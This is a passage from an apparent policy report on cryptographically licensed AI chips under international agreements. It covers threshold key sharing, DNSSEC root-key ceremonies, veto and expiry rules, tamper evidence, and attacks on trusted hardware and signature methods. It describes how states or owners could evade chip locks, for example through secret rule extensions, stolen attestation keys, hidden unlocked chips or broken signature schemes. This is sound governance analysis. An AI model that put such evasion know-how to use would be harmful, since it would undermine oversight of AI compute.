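The shares become 4, 1 and 9, but the key is still 7, so nothing changes for the chips. Old and new shares don't work together. Party 1's old share and party 2's new one would give 2 × 10 − 1 = 19, and dividing by 11 leaves 8, the wrong key. Members can use a similar procedure to compute a share for a newcomer, again without reassembling the key.

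The old shares still work with one another, though. If parties 1 and 2 both kept their original numbers, 10 and 2, they could still produce valid signatures. Under a 3-of-5 rule, three former members who had kept shares from the same period could license any chip that accepted the key, even if they had left years apart. One former member could do the same with two current members who had secretly kept their old shares.

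The parties therefore need at least three of the five old shares to be destroyed, but nobody can prove that every copy of a share is gone. Security modules that never release their shares would provide some evidence. Short licences wouldn't help, because the former members could keep signing new ones.

The parties have to change the public key to make the old shares useless. A chip with protected, rewritable memory could accept a message that contains the next key and is signed with the current one. Anyone with enough old shares could also sign such a message, so the parties would need to change the key before too many members had left. Chips that never received the message, including hidden ones, would still accept the old key.

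### Generating a key that no party can rig

If one party generates the key and hands out the shares, it can keep a copy of the key. Distributed key generation avoids this by making the key the sum of numbers that the parties choose separately and keep secret. For example, three parties might choose 3, 9 and 6. These add up to 18, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 11, so the key is 7. Each party knows only its own number, so none of them knows the key.

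Each party then splits its number with its own random line and sends every party one point. Each party adds up the points it has received to get its share of the total. As long as one honest party chooses its number at random and keeps it secret, the others cannot work out the key.

A party could still try to cheat when everyone publishes the public counterparts of their secret numbers, which combine to form the joint public key. The last to publish could subtract the others' contributions from its own, leaving a joint public key whose private key it alone knew. To prevent this, all the parties first publish hashes of their contributions, so that nobody can change theirs later. Each party also proves that it knows the secret number behind its public one. Similar checks let a party detect a false share.

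Each state can use its own computers and software for this. If batches of chips have different keys, the parties would have to repeat the procedure for each batch.

### The internet's root key

The closest working precedent is DNSSEC, an extension of the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into network addresses. DNSSEC adds signatures to DNS answers so that computers can detect forged ones. Trust in those signatures starts from a single key, the root key signing key, which the nonprofit ICANN manages through public ceremonies (Arends, 2026, *Root KSK Rollover 2026*).

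IANA, the part of ICANN that looks after the DNS root, sets out its signing rules in *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025). The signing key stays inside a hardware security module. Three of seven "crypto officers" must insert their cards before the module will sign, and they must stay for as long as it is active. The officers come from separate organisations with no ties to those that run the root. The policy sets every card's PIN to 11223344 and publishes it, so the security depends on who has the cards.

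A second key encrypts the backups. Seven other people each hold a share of it, and five shares are enough to reconstruct it. No person or organisation may hold the complete key. Each holder must prove once a year that they still have their share.

This design combines secret sharing with shared access to a machine. It isn't threshold signing, because the module holds the whole signing key, which makes recovery easier. If three backup shares are lost, the remaining four cannot reconstruct the encryption key, but a working module still contains it. A threshold scheme that lost too many shares would have no complete copy of the key to recover from.

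New keys are also generated inside a module. Witnesses can confirm that the operators followed the script and that nobody removed the device, but they can't see how the module generated its random numbers. If the cards' chain of custody breaks while couriers are taking a new key to the other site, the key is considered compromised under the policy and can't be used. Rival states could adopt the use of witnesses, published scripts and custody rules, but would probably prefer distributed key generation to trusting one manufacturer's module.

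The ceremonies usually take place four times a year, which would be far too rarely to sign daily licences. The root handles frequent signing with two levels of keys. At each ceremony, officers use the root key to approve operational keys, which a different operator uses for everyday signing over the next three months. An agreement could copy this arrangement, but whoever held an operational key would be the sole Licensor for those three months, so the parties would have to share that key as well.

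IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* shows that when the pandemic kept officers from travelling, a ceremony in April 2020 approved keys for the following three quarters, and the next took place ten months later. Under a rule added that month, the root key's operator keeps such advance signatures and releases them only as their dates approach. A licensing agreement could similarly have a neutral custodian, instead of the Prover, hold reserve licences until they are nearly due.

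### The latest change of root key

On 11 October 2026 the DNS root switched to a new key, KSK-2024. This was the second change of key since signing began in 2010. ICANN had generated the key in April 2024, a day after replacing two of the people who hold backup shares. It had also generated a successor in 2023, but says it abandoned that key because new hardware modules required a new one.

The new key appeared in the DNS in January 2025. Resolvers, the servers that look up names, can automatically learn to trust a new key if they see it signed by the current key for 30 days. More than 95% of the resolvers that reported their status had adopted the new key before the switch. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, relays ICANN's statement that the switch went as planned, although ICANN was assessing reports that it had affected some systems.

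The old key remains trusted for now, but ICANN will revoke it on 11 January 2027 and remove it from the DNS on 22 March, according to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. The ceremony schedule lists its deletion in late April, a day before ICANN generates the next key. IANA now plans to change keys every three years so that software and procedures stay ready for key changes.

A resolver that misses the key change can no longer verify answers, so its operator has a strong reason to fix it. But an operator of a hidden AI chip who could get licences from former key holders would want the chip to keep trusting the old key.

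### Standards for threshold signatures

NIST has no standard for threshold signatures yet. In January 2026 it published the final version of its call for proposals, Brandão and Peralta's *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (2026), to gather reference material that could support later recommendations. At that point, Brandao (2026) expected full submissions in October (*Threshold Call, Previews, Workshop*). Teams instead finished the last of three rounds of preview talks that month, and NIST had not yet set new deadlines. Each submission will need a specification, open-source code, test results and notes on patents.

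The 60 previews cover signatures and several other kinds of cryptography. The signature schemes include FROST, a threshold version of Schnorr signatures, and several designs for threshold ECDSA. FROST and the ECDSA designs all rely on elliptic curves, which have recently come under more suspicion.

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move to quantum-resistant cryptography immediately. Officials said there was no immediate threat (Otto 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). But Valsorda (2026, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*) concluded from the advisory's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Hurst (2026, *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*) was less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance had already favoured larger curves. Garrett (2026,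 *What do we do with keys?*) points out that the NSA leaves some methods off its approved list that it does not consider insecure.

If Valsorda is right, an attacker might be able to calculate the signing key from the public key in a chip. The attacker would then not need any of the shares, however many parties held them. Separate signatures offer some protection, since the parties can use different signing methods and an attacker would have to break enough of them to reach *k*.

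ML-DSA is a safer basis for new chips. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its quantum-resistant standards, which include ML-DSA, and urged organisations to adopt them faster. Three of the previews, Mithril, Quorus and TALUS, propose threshold versions of ML-DSA. These are harder to build than threshold Schnorr because an ML-DSA signer has to discard many attempted signatures that might leak information about the key, and several signers have to do this together without revealing the discarded attempts to one another. The Mithril and TALUS teams have also reported patents or pending patents that may apply.

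An agreement drafted now, before a threshold standard exists, could have each party sign separately with ordinary ML-DSA. This approach would need larger locks and a secure way to update the list of members in every chip.

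## Vetoes, deadlock and expiry in shared licensing

Parties that share control must choose how many of them need to sign. The best number depends on what they are signing, because refusing to approve a new rule has different effects from refusing to issue a licence.

### Rule changes and licences

In an agreement built on flexHEGs, the secure processors whose rules can change after manufacture, the parties would decide on both rule changes and licences. A rule change alters what every chip will do, for instance by lowering the limit on the size of training runs. If the parties reject a rule change, the old rule normally stays in force and the chips keep working, whereas the chips stop if the parties refuse a licence.

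The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) shows the same difference without using hardware licences. Its council, initially the United States and China, would change the rules only by consensus, so a disagreement would leave the rules unchanged. The treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so a disagreement between the inspectors would prevent the run.

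If everyone must approve a new restriction, the party most tolerant of risk determines how strict the rules are, as Aarne and Petrie point out. But when a training run needs unanimous approval, the most cautious party decides whether it goes ahead.

The parties could also link the two decisions. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each licence could state the oldest version of the rules that a chip may use. A chip with an older version would have to update before it could run, so the Licensor could enforce rule changes by issuing licences only for the new version.

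### Who can block a new rule

Aarne and Petrie start with a small group of "approvers", made up of major states or blocs, who would all have to sign any rule change. The manufacturer would put the approvers' public keys into each processor during assembly. Requiring every signature would make it hard for one group to use the rules for its own political ends. Having more approvers would offer more protection against abuse, but they would take longer to agree and would probably include one with a higher tolerance for risk.

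The main alternative is a supermajority, in which a change needs *k* of *n* votes. Some states could have more votes than others, and a large multinational company might have enough bargaining power to obtain a vote. As with licences, blocking a change takes *n* − *k* + 1 votes. Aarne and Petrie give the number as *n* − *k*, which is one too few. If a change needs 70 of 100 votes, a state with 30 can't block it because the other 70 are enough to pass it, so the state would need 31.

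If a major state had too few votes to veto a rule, the others could pass one that slowed a type of chip used mainly in that state, perhaps to make the state share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to demand enough votes for a veto.

If a change needs *k* of 100 votes, a state needs 101 − *k* votes to veto it. For three major states to have a veto each, 3 × (101 − *k*) can be at most 100, so *k* must be at least 68. At 68, each of the three needs 33 votes, which leaves one vote for the rest of the world. That vote never affects the result, because the three major states must all agree to any change and their 99 votes are enough to pass it. If *k* is 80, each major state needs only 21 votes for a veto, which leaves 37 for everyone else. A change then needs all three major states and at least 17 of the other votes. The higher threshold gives smaller states influence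 over the result but makes deadlock more likely.

States might accept a system without vetoes if they were worried that one state would become too powerful but didn't know which. Each would risk being outvoted in return for some protection against the others.

Minor changes could need fewer votes. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for updates to the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a number within an agreed range. For example, the parties could agree unanimously that the training limit must stay between 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> operations, then let a majority move it within that range.

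### When any one state can issue a licence

Petrie and colleagues list three rules for shared operating licences. A chip could require approval from any one of a set of governments, from a majority, or from all of them. The table shows how each rule would affect state A's chips if A, B and C were the Licensors.

| Signatures needed | To stop A's chips | To keep A's chips running |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | A, B and C must all refuse | One of the three must sign |
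| Any two | Two of the three must refuse | A and one other state can sign |
| All three | Any one can refuse | All three must sign |

Aarne and Petrie suggest the any-one rule as a protection against abuse. Since a single signature keeps chips running, disabling anyone's chips requires agreement among all the major states. One government could not shut down a foreign company or pressure a small country in this way if another Licensor was willing to sign.

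The same rule lets any one of the major states license a violator. If A breaks the agreement, it can sign its own licences, and B and C cannot stop it through the licensing system. For A's own chips, this differs little from Prover-controlled licensing. The any-one rule therefore restrains only actors that no major state will protect, such as a terrorist group or a company that has lost its government's support. The parties could make A's chips reject A's signature, but an ally could still sign for it.

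An ally might also do so secretly. Petrie and Aarne think proving a state had not signed something would probably require evidence from every device containing its key.

Unanimous licensing would prevent a violator from relying on one ally, but it would also let any party stop everyone's chips. Each site that holds a key would become a security risk for the Prover, since an attack there could end all licensing. Harack and colleagues therefore recommend seriously considering rules that don't need consensus, though they don't endorse a particular one.

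With a two-of-three rule, no state acting alone could shut down another's chips or license its own. But two allied states could shut down the third's chips, and a state that violated the agreement could keep its chips licensed with the support of one other state.

### What happens when the rules expire

A new restriction has little effect if chip owners can keep using the old rules. The parties could rely on each chip to report which version it is running and threaten to retaliate against anyone who falls behind. But a state might delay installing a stricter version until its rivals had installed it, and for a while only that state would be able to break the new rules.

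Aarne and Petrie therefore favour compulsory updates, with chips locking when a version expires, for example after three months. The first versions might last only a month so that engineers could fix faults quickly. The parties could lengthen the lifespan of each version as the system became more reliable, or shorten it if AI was developing too fast for the rules to keep up.

A chip could measure time with a secure clock or by counting its own working cycles, but Petrie and Aarne warn that an operator could save up time on a cycle counter by secretly leaving the chip unused. A state could therefore store chips with permissive rules and use them after everyone else had adopted stricter ones.

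Frequent renewals are also a burden for sites that keep their computers offline. Petrie and Aarne suggest a data diode, a link that physically lets data travel in only one direction. It could deliver licences without letting secrets leak out, but it wouldn't work with licences that require the chip to send a nonce first.

If the rules expire unless renewed, any party that can veto a new version can also shut down the chips. Suppose that A, B and C must all approve each version of the rules, and the current one expires on 30 June. A wants a lower training limit, B rejects it, and C refuses to sign anything until the others share their technology. If they still disagree on 1 July, every covered chip locks, even though nobody has broken the agreement.

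As the deadline approached, the state that could best manage without its chips would have the strongest bargaining position, especially if it had secretly learned to bypass its own locks.

In the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, expiry would restore the old training limits instead of stopping the chips. The head of the treaty's technical body could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. A deadlock would therefore not cause a shutdown, but it would be dangerous if the emergency was real and the council needed more than a month to agree.

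### Extending the old rules

Aarne and Petrie suggest that extending the current rules should require fewer approvers than introducing new ones. In the example, C's demand for technology would be much less of a threat if A and B could extend the current rules for another three months.

If one signature is enough for an extension, the chips lock only if every approver refuses. If an extension needs a majority, some approvers can still block it to pressure the others. With three approvers, an extension needs two signatures, so any two could refuse together and make demands of the third. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome this, because it could help a group win a fairer distribution of AI's benefits or stronger safety rules.

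Easy extensions also favour whoever prefers the current rules. Suppose new research shows that the training limit is too high. Lowering it requires unanimity, but keeping it requires only a majority, or perhaps a single signature. A state that benefits from the high limit can reject every replacement without worrying that its chips will lock. Easy extensions prevent a shutdown, but they also remove a deadline that might have forced the parties to compromise.

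### Signing old and new rules

Extensions can be used to cheat. Suppose all three approvers sign version 8 of the rules, which lowers the training limit. If one signature can extend version 7, A could publicly support version 8 while secretly signing an extension of version 7 for use in some of its own data centres. The chips there could not detect that version 8 existed, so they would continue to enforce the old limit.

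If an extension required more signatures, A would need accomplices, but it would also take fewer approvers to block a legitimate extension.

The chips could also prove which version they were running. With rollback protection, a chip that had installed version 8 could not return to version 7. But A could claim that some chips had been lost in transit and install the secret extension on them, as in the missing chips problem.

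If chips also needed licences that specified a minimum version, a licence requiring version 8 would not work on a chip running version 7. This would help only if A could not itself issue a licence that accepted version 7. Under the any-one rule, A could sign both that licence and the secret extension.

Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a flexHEG processor, which would add a serial number or time stamp to everything it signed and keep a record. If the processor had already signed version 8 to take effect on 1 July, it would not extend version 7 beyond that date. If A extended version 7 first, the processor would not sign version 8, and the other approvers would notice that A's signature was missing.

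This depends on A having no other copy of its key. A backup would be useful if the processor failed, but a second processor that didn't share the first one's record could sign a conflicting document. A would also have the signing device in its own territory, where its laboratories could try to open it. The others might still discover a problem from the serial numbers if they saw documents 41 and 43 and asked for number 42, but the chips would not detect that a document was missing. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of such a system to further research.

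### A baseline that always runs

Chips could fall back to the guaranteed minimum described earlier instead of locking. This would allow work on small clusters and permanently approved tasks, so nobody could use the system to suppress small AI models everywhere. Petrie and colleagues compare this "baseline ruleset" to a bill of rights.

A baseline would make deadlock much less harmful. If the baseline covered most uses other than AI research and development, the parties might not need a way to extend expired rules. A state might also be more willing to accept majority voting, since it could reject a new version and use the baseline instead. But Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

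The parties would have to decide how much computing to protect. Petrie and Aarne note that a generous baseline would weaken the agreement, while a very small one would be almost the same as none. One possible size comes from the draft treaty, which would leave clusters of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, unmonitored. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second per chip assumed in earlier examples, they would take about 50 years to reach a training limit of 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

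A safe baseline could become dangerous as AI methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, developers would need only 1/81 as much, so the same 16 chips could match the results of the original 50-year run in about seven months. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research partly to prevent this. A permanent baseline would need similar protection, because owners could refuse any update that reduced it.

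The power to approve tasks permanently would also need limits, because a state that could approve its own tasks could exempt itself from the shared rules. Even a well-designed baseline of permanently approved tasks may be too difficult for early flexHEGs, which would have to check how chips were connected and which approved program they were running.

The parties could instead avoid compulsory updates by agreeing that the rules may only become more permissive. Aarne and Petrie call this a "ratchet". They imagine starting with a ban on most large computations after a serious AI incident, then gradually adding exceptions. A deadlock would leave the existing restrictions in place without locking the chips, and owners would have no reason to fear harsher rules later. But the parties could not add a restriction in response to a newly discovered danger, or force owners to fix a security flaw.

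### The case for a veto

Aarne and Petrie also present the view that no major party should have to accept frontier AI development without its consent, whereas the remedies so far treat the power to block everyone as a problem. If a system built in one country could endanger people everywhere, other countries have a strong claim to a say before anyone builds it. Under this view, a deadlock means that the developers have not yet persuaded everyone they are putting at risk.

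A veto over all computing would be simple to build but very disruptive. A narrower veto could cover only training runs that went beyond existing systems, or large new deployments. The parties could also put research and ordinary use on separate chips. A veto would then stop only the research chips, while the others continued under a baseline that let people use existing AI systems.

This separation is difficult because people can use existing AI systems to do AI research. Aarne and Petrie describe a feedback loop in which a state devotes more computing to AI research assistants, which find better methods and so produce better assistants. A baseline that allowed unlimited use of existing models could therefore let research continue during a veto, but one strict enough to prevent this might also interrupt ordinary business.

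Under shared licensing, as under verifier-controlled licensing, a lagging state could veto licenses until the leader shares its technology. If the agreement is meant to preserve the balance of power as well as prevent accidents, that state's fear of falling further behind is a relevant reason to object.

The leading state would probably prefer to offer something narrower than a veto. Aarne and Petrie discuss one such option, a promise not to develop technology that would undermine other states' nuclear deterrents. But it is hard to anticipate every technology that might do this, and by the time an unexpected one appeared, the lagging states might be too weak to negotiate. They therefore have a reason to demand a veto early, while they still have other leverage.

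A veto can delay only the development it covers. If a state outside the agreement has enough unlicensed chips, the members may block one another while that state continues developing AI. The argument for a veto is therefore strongest when the agreement includes nearly everyone who could build frontier AI.

### Smaller states

A system run by a few major powers gives smaller states little reason to join. Giving each smaller state a veto would make agreement very difficult, so Aarne and Petrie suggest that these states act together as a single approver. They could share one key through threshold signatures.

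The bloc would need its own voting rule. Suppose it has 20 members and 14 must agree before it signs. Seven members could then stop it from signing, and if the main agreement required unanimity, those seven could block a rule change for the whole world. If the bloc needed only 11 votes, it would take ten members to block a change, but up to nine could be bound by a rule they had opposed.

Major states might try to influence the bloc by offering aid or cheap chips to a few of its members. A secret ballot could make such deals harder to enforce, but it would also prevent citizens from seeing how their governments voted.

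The any-one rule for licences would give small states a different kind of protection. A country with no vote could keep its chips running as long as one major state was willing to license them. It would need to stay on good terms with that state, and would have no defence if all the Licensors refused.

Scher and colleagues give smaller states less power. The council could invite other members of the agreement to join its debates and see sensitive information, but not to vote. It could also expand to include countries with particular leverage over AI development. Scher and colleagues keep the number of decision-makers small so that the agreement can respond quickly.

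Control over chip production is one source of leverage, and Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips. Its disputed status complicates membership, but Scher and colleagues suggest that it could accept the rules and inspections through a separate arrangement, as it already does for nuclear facilities. Taiwan would then have obligations under the agreement but no clear way to get a vote.

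## How the lock can fail, and how placement changes the damage

No voting rule can control a chip that runs without a valid licence. A chip can do this if somebody tampers with it, if its firmware or circuits contain a flaw, if somebody breaks the signature method, or if it never had a lock. These failures are possible whoever issues the licences. Failures of signing keys and communications depend more on placement, which determines who keeps the keys and which messages have to get through.

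### Levels of attacker

Ansari sorts attackers into three levels by their resources. Commercial actors want to avoid licence costs or reporting duties, and mostly look for weaknesses in firmware or in how a chip checks its licences. Ansari thinks current security features can in principle stop them. Well-funded groups outside government can also attack the hardware, though only on selected chips. For example, they can infer secrets from a chip's power use or disturb its power supply to cause errors. States have laboratories that can take chips apart, map their circuits and alter them.

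O'Gara and colleagues use a scale from CNAS that also considers how much an attacker minds being caught. A covert attacker will spend heavily but wants to stay hidden, while an open attacker will spend even more and doesn't care about being caught. A state that cheats while remaining in an agreement is a covert attacker, and it becomes an open one if it leaves and starts unlocking its chips. Petrie designed his security blocks mainly to resist a secret billion-dollar project outside government, and he treats a state openly unlocking its chips as a more ambitious test.

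### Why a state with the chips is the hardest case

A state can work on its own chips in private for as long as it likes, and can ruin many of them while it learns. It may be able to order a chip company to hand over designs that other attackers would have to reconstruct. Petrie adds that a state may know of unpublished weaknesses in cryptography. Harack and colleagues consider tamper resistance very difficult to achieve against a state willing to spend significant time and money.

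Unlocking a data centre is much harder than unlocking one chip in a laboratory. Ansari argues that editing the circuits of thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible, even for a highly capable state. This argument is strongest for locks spread throughout a chip and weaker for locks on pods and racks, which Harack and colleagues think might be easy to rework. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres, so reworking hardware on an industrial scale is possible when the parts come apart easily.

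Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for a well-defended security block, since smartcards and payment terminals need extra circuitry to resist power measurements and induced errors. Petrie's main design doesn't need the protection against power measurements, because its blocks store only a public key and have no secret to reveal. They would still need protection against induced errors, but even if this tripled their size, 10,000 blocks would use only about 1.5% of an H100's transistors.

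The microscopes and circuit-editing equipment used in these attacks are also getting cheaper, according to O'Gara and colleagues. They suggest using several chip designs, so that a weakness found in one design doesn't unlock every chip, and fixing known weaknesses in each new generation. With a new generation every two years or so, attackers would often have to start again. But an agreement that slowed AI development might also slow the replacement of chips, which would give attackers more time with each design.

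### Tamper evidence

O'Gara and colleagues distinguish several levels of protection. Tamper-proof hardware would defeat every relevant attacker. Tamper-resistant hardware makes an attack too expensive for some attackers. Tamper-evident hardware may not stop an attack, but it lets an inspector detect one quickly and cheaply.

Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for states, and compares it with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. A seal on a nuclear store makes it hard for a government to hide a break-in, though it won't keep the government out. Designers of AI chips would likewise only have to make tampering hard to conceal, which is more realistic than making it impossible.

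The inspectors would need access to the chips, including broken ones, because AI chips fail often enough that a state could cut some open and report them as scrap. The agreement could require members to hand over every failed chip, or at least show it to an inspector. Tamper evidence does little against a state that has already expelled the inspectors. The value of the lock then depends on how long the state needs to get past it.

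Hardware can also respond to tampering by deleting its keys or disabling the chip. These defences may stop working when the power is off, so O'Gara and colleagues discuss enclosures whose tiny manufacturing variations generate a key. Opening the enclosure changes these variations, so the hardware can no longer recover the key. False alarms are a serious drawback. If each chip's enclosure gave one false alarm every 100 years on average, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 1,000 a year.

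### Attacks on trusted hardware in 2025

Current commercial security features are much weaker than a treaty would need. Many server processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area meant to keep programs and data secret even from whoever controls the machine. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published *TEE.fail*, an attack that reads the traffic between a server processor and its memory. According to The Hacker News (2025), the equipment cost less than $1,000. The researchers extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors, including some that were fully updated.

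Some of these were attestation keys, which a processor uses to sign reports about what it is running. Anyone with a copy of such a key can forge the reports. The researchers showed they could use stolen keys to defeat the confidential computing feature on Nvidia's AI chips and run AI workloads without its protections.

Two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had become public a few weeks earlier. Intel (2025) said those were specific to an older generation of its server processors, but confirmed that the new work also applied to recent ones. It still considers such physical attacks outside the scope of its products' protections. AMD gives the same reason for planning no mitigations (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025).

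None of these attacks bypassed an operating licence. A chip needs only a public key to check licences, so stealing its secrets wouldn't help an attacker forge licences. However, an attacker with a stolen attestation key might be able to forge reports of how many licences a chip had accepted or which firmware it was running. This matters most under Prover-controlled licensing, where the Verifier depends on such reports to discover licences that the Prover has kept secret. A Verifier that signs the licences has its own record of them.

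### Faulty firmware and Nvidia's mining limiter

Petrie points out that if a manufacturer signs and releases firmware with a flawed licence check, an owner can exploit the flaw indefinitely on any chip that still accepts that version. A later release fixes the problem only if the owner installs it and it raises the chip's minimum firmware version. Compulsory updates would limit the damage, but would also give power to whoever approves them.

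In 2021, Nvidia tried a simpler restriction. It limited how fast some of its graphics cards could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, hoping to keep them available for gamers. Within weeks, it accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit from one model in some configurations. By May 2022, mining software could restore the cards' full speed.

The limiter is an imperfect precedent because it had to recognise one kind of work and slow only that, whereas a basic licence check applies to everything the chip does. Petrie expected licensing to be simpler to build for this reason. But the people who defeated the limiter were commercial users, the weakest of Ansari's three levels, and the accidental release involved no attacker. An agreement therefore needs outside testing of every firmware release as well as protection against tampering.

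### Flaws from the factory

Ansari thinks states pose a more serious threat by compromising the supply chain than by attacking finished chips. One hidden change to a design or manufacturing process can affect an entire production run. O'Gara and colleagues note that as chips grow more complex, such changes become harder to discover, but security circuits also become harder for outsiders to find and attack.

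A hidden flaw in the lock could let its maker disable or spy on the buyer's chips. A state that buys chips designed in a rival country therefore has reason to inspect the lock, even if it will issue its own licences.

### Chips without a lock

A state with enough hidden, unlocked chips does not need to break a lock. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as AI methods improved and developers needed fewer chips, finding hidden chips would be the first part of enforcement to fail. Epoch AI did not trace about 4.5 million advanced AI chips to a particular company, and it attributes 1.12 million of these to China.

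A site just too small for satellites to detect reliably could hold nearly 10,000 H100s, enough to reach the earlier examples' training limit in about a month. Stronger locks on declared chips would not prevent this. The number of unlocked chips also keeps growing as long as manufacturers sell chips without the mechanism, so O'Gara and colleagues particularly value methods that can cover existing hardware.

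### When somebody breaks the signature method

Breaking a signature method means finding a practical way to produce valid signatures without the signing key. Anyone who did this could write licences for every chip that relied on the method. Unlike tampering, this takes no work on individual chips and leaves no physical marks.

Two developments in late 2026 made this danger more pressing. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which ML-DSA is based on. One described a new attack for a future quantum computer, while the other three supported the security of lattice systems. The attack is far from practical because it would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe (Martin, 2026, *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). Anthropic still said the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices".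 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to keep to their existing timetables for adopting quantum-resistant methods (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*).

Two days later, US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use. In new guidance, the NSA told operators of sensitive government systems to remove several unapproved methods, including some widely used to sign software (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The guidance did not say that anyone had broken them. The NCSC then confirmed a new and valid discovery, separate from Anthropic's lattice work. Its technology chief would not name the affected methods or say whether the threat involved quantum computers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from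 Anthropic research*).

If the affected methods include 256-bit elliptic curves, as Valsorda suspects, Petrie's main security block would be vulnerable, and nobody could change its permanent circuits. The NSA warned that buyers of equipment without quantum-resistant protection might face "costly hardware replacement". Petrie's and Aarne's estimates suggest that replacing AI chips could take about four to eight years.

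Otto describes the ability to change methods quickly as the real measure of readiness. Firmware locks can change methods more quickly, but the update that installs the new method also depends on a signature. If an attacker could forge the manufacturer's signature, secure boot would accept firmware with no licence check. The parties would therefore have to update both the licence check and secure boot before an attacker could exploit the weakness, but the part of secure boot that checks signatures may be permanent.

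Official deadlines could also arrive during a new chip's working life. A US presidential order requires the government's most important systems to adopt quantum-resistant signatures by 2031. A chip that went on sale in 2029 with only an elliptic-curve lock could still be in use in 2034. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's approach to the wider change. NIST also said experts urgently needed to revisit their projections, because AI was providing much stronger tools for analysing cryptography.

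Secrecy creates another problem for an agreement between rivals. The NCSC learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, but a rival state could not expect to be told. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that the US government has not publicly named the weakened methods. He also cites a Reuters report that the NSA has made AI companies shut down their cryptography research. Even under distributed licensing, a party that knew of a practical attack before the others could forge licences for its own chips while the others still trusted the system.

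### Mixing signature methods

A chip could require two valid signatures on each licence, made by different methods, so that an attacker would have to break both. If someone broke one method, the genuine Licensor could still produce both signatures, so the chips would keep running and the other method would still protect the lock. Alternatively, different security blocks on the same chip could use different methods. Someone who broke one method could then restart only some of the blocks, so the chip's results would still be wrong.

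Mixing methods also lets designers use new cryptography without relying on it entirely. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) was surprised by the NSA's advice because the available quantum-resistant algorithms are all relatively new. A lock that required both an elliptic-curve signature and an ML-DSA signature would remain secure as long as either method remained unbroken.

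Combining signature methods helps only if they have different weaknesses. Pairing elliptic curves with RSA, an older signature method, would give little protection against a quantum computer, which could break both. ML-DSA relies on different mathematics, but is less reassuring as the only partner after Anthropic's results. Another option is SLH-DSA, a NIST standard that relies only on the security of hash functions. Its public keys can be as small as 32 bytes, which suits a chip, but its signatures are at least 7,856 bytes. If every block had its own signature, a chip with 10,000 blocks would need about 79 megabytes of signatures for each renewal. Signing one hash for all the blocks, as described earlier for threshold signatures, would avoid most of this data.

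Petrie also proposes blocks that share a secret 256-bit key with the Licensor instead of using a public key. These resist quantum computers, but a million chips with 10,000 such blocks each would require the Licensor to store 320 gigabytes of secret keys. Anyone who copied those keys could license all the chips, and the factory that installed them might keep a copy. Using only 100 of these blocks per chip would reduce the storage to 3.2 gigabytes, but an attacker who had broken the other methods would then have to physically defeat only 100 blocks per chip.

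In distributed licensing with separate signatures, every party should sign with every signature method. If a 3-of-5 system lets each party choose one of two methods, an attacker who breaks the method used by two parties can forge their signatures and needs only one of the other three to approve a licence. If all five parties must sign with both methods, breaking one method doesn't let the attacker forge any party's approval.

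Mixed methods are the best available protection for public keys that nobody can change, and the extra circuitry seems worth its cost on chips that people will use for years. But they make it easier to lose control of the chips by accident, because when every licence needs signatures from two different keys, losing either key stops the chips. Both keys therefore need backups.

### Failures under each placement

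The table covers the case where the Prover holds the chips and wants them to keep running. "Any" means the failure is possible under every placement.

| Failure | Placement | Who gains | Who is harmed | Can the others detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering with chips | Any | Whoever holds the chips | Parties that rely on the lock | Probably, if inspectors can examine the chips |
| Faulty firmware | Any | Owners who keep the flawed version | Parties that rely on the lock | Yes, if the chips' version reports are genuine |
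| Hidden factory flaw | Any | The maker or a government that directs it | The other parties | Only by examining chips closely, and perhaps not then |
| Broken signature method | Any | Chip holders who know how to exploit it | Parties that rely on the lock | Difficult, because forged licences look genuine |
| Chips without a lock | Any | Their owner | Parties that keep the agreement | Probably at large sites, less so at small ones |
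| Stolen key | Prover-controlled | Companies or smugglers with the Prover's chips | Both governments | By comparing chip reports with issued licences |
| Stolen key | Verifier-controlled | Prover | Verifier | By comparing chip reports with issued licences |
| Stolen key | Distributed | A thief with *k* shares and access to chips | The other parties | Difficult, because copying a share leaves the original in place |
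| Secret use of a key | Prover-controlled | Prover | Verifier | Yes, if monitoring of the server or chips is reliable |
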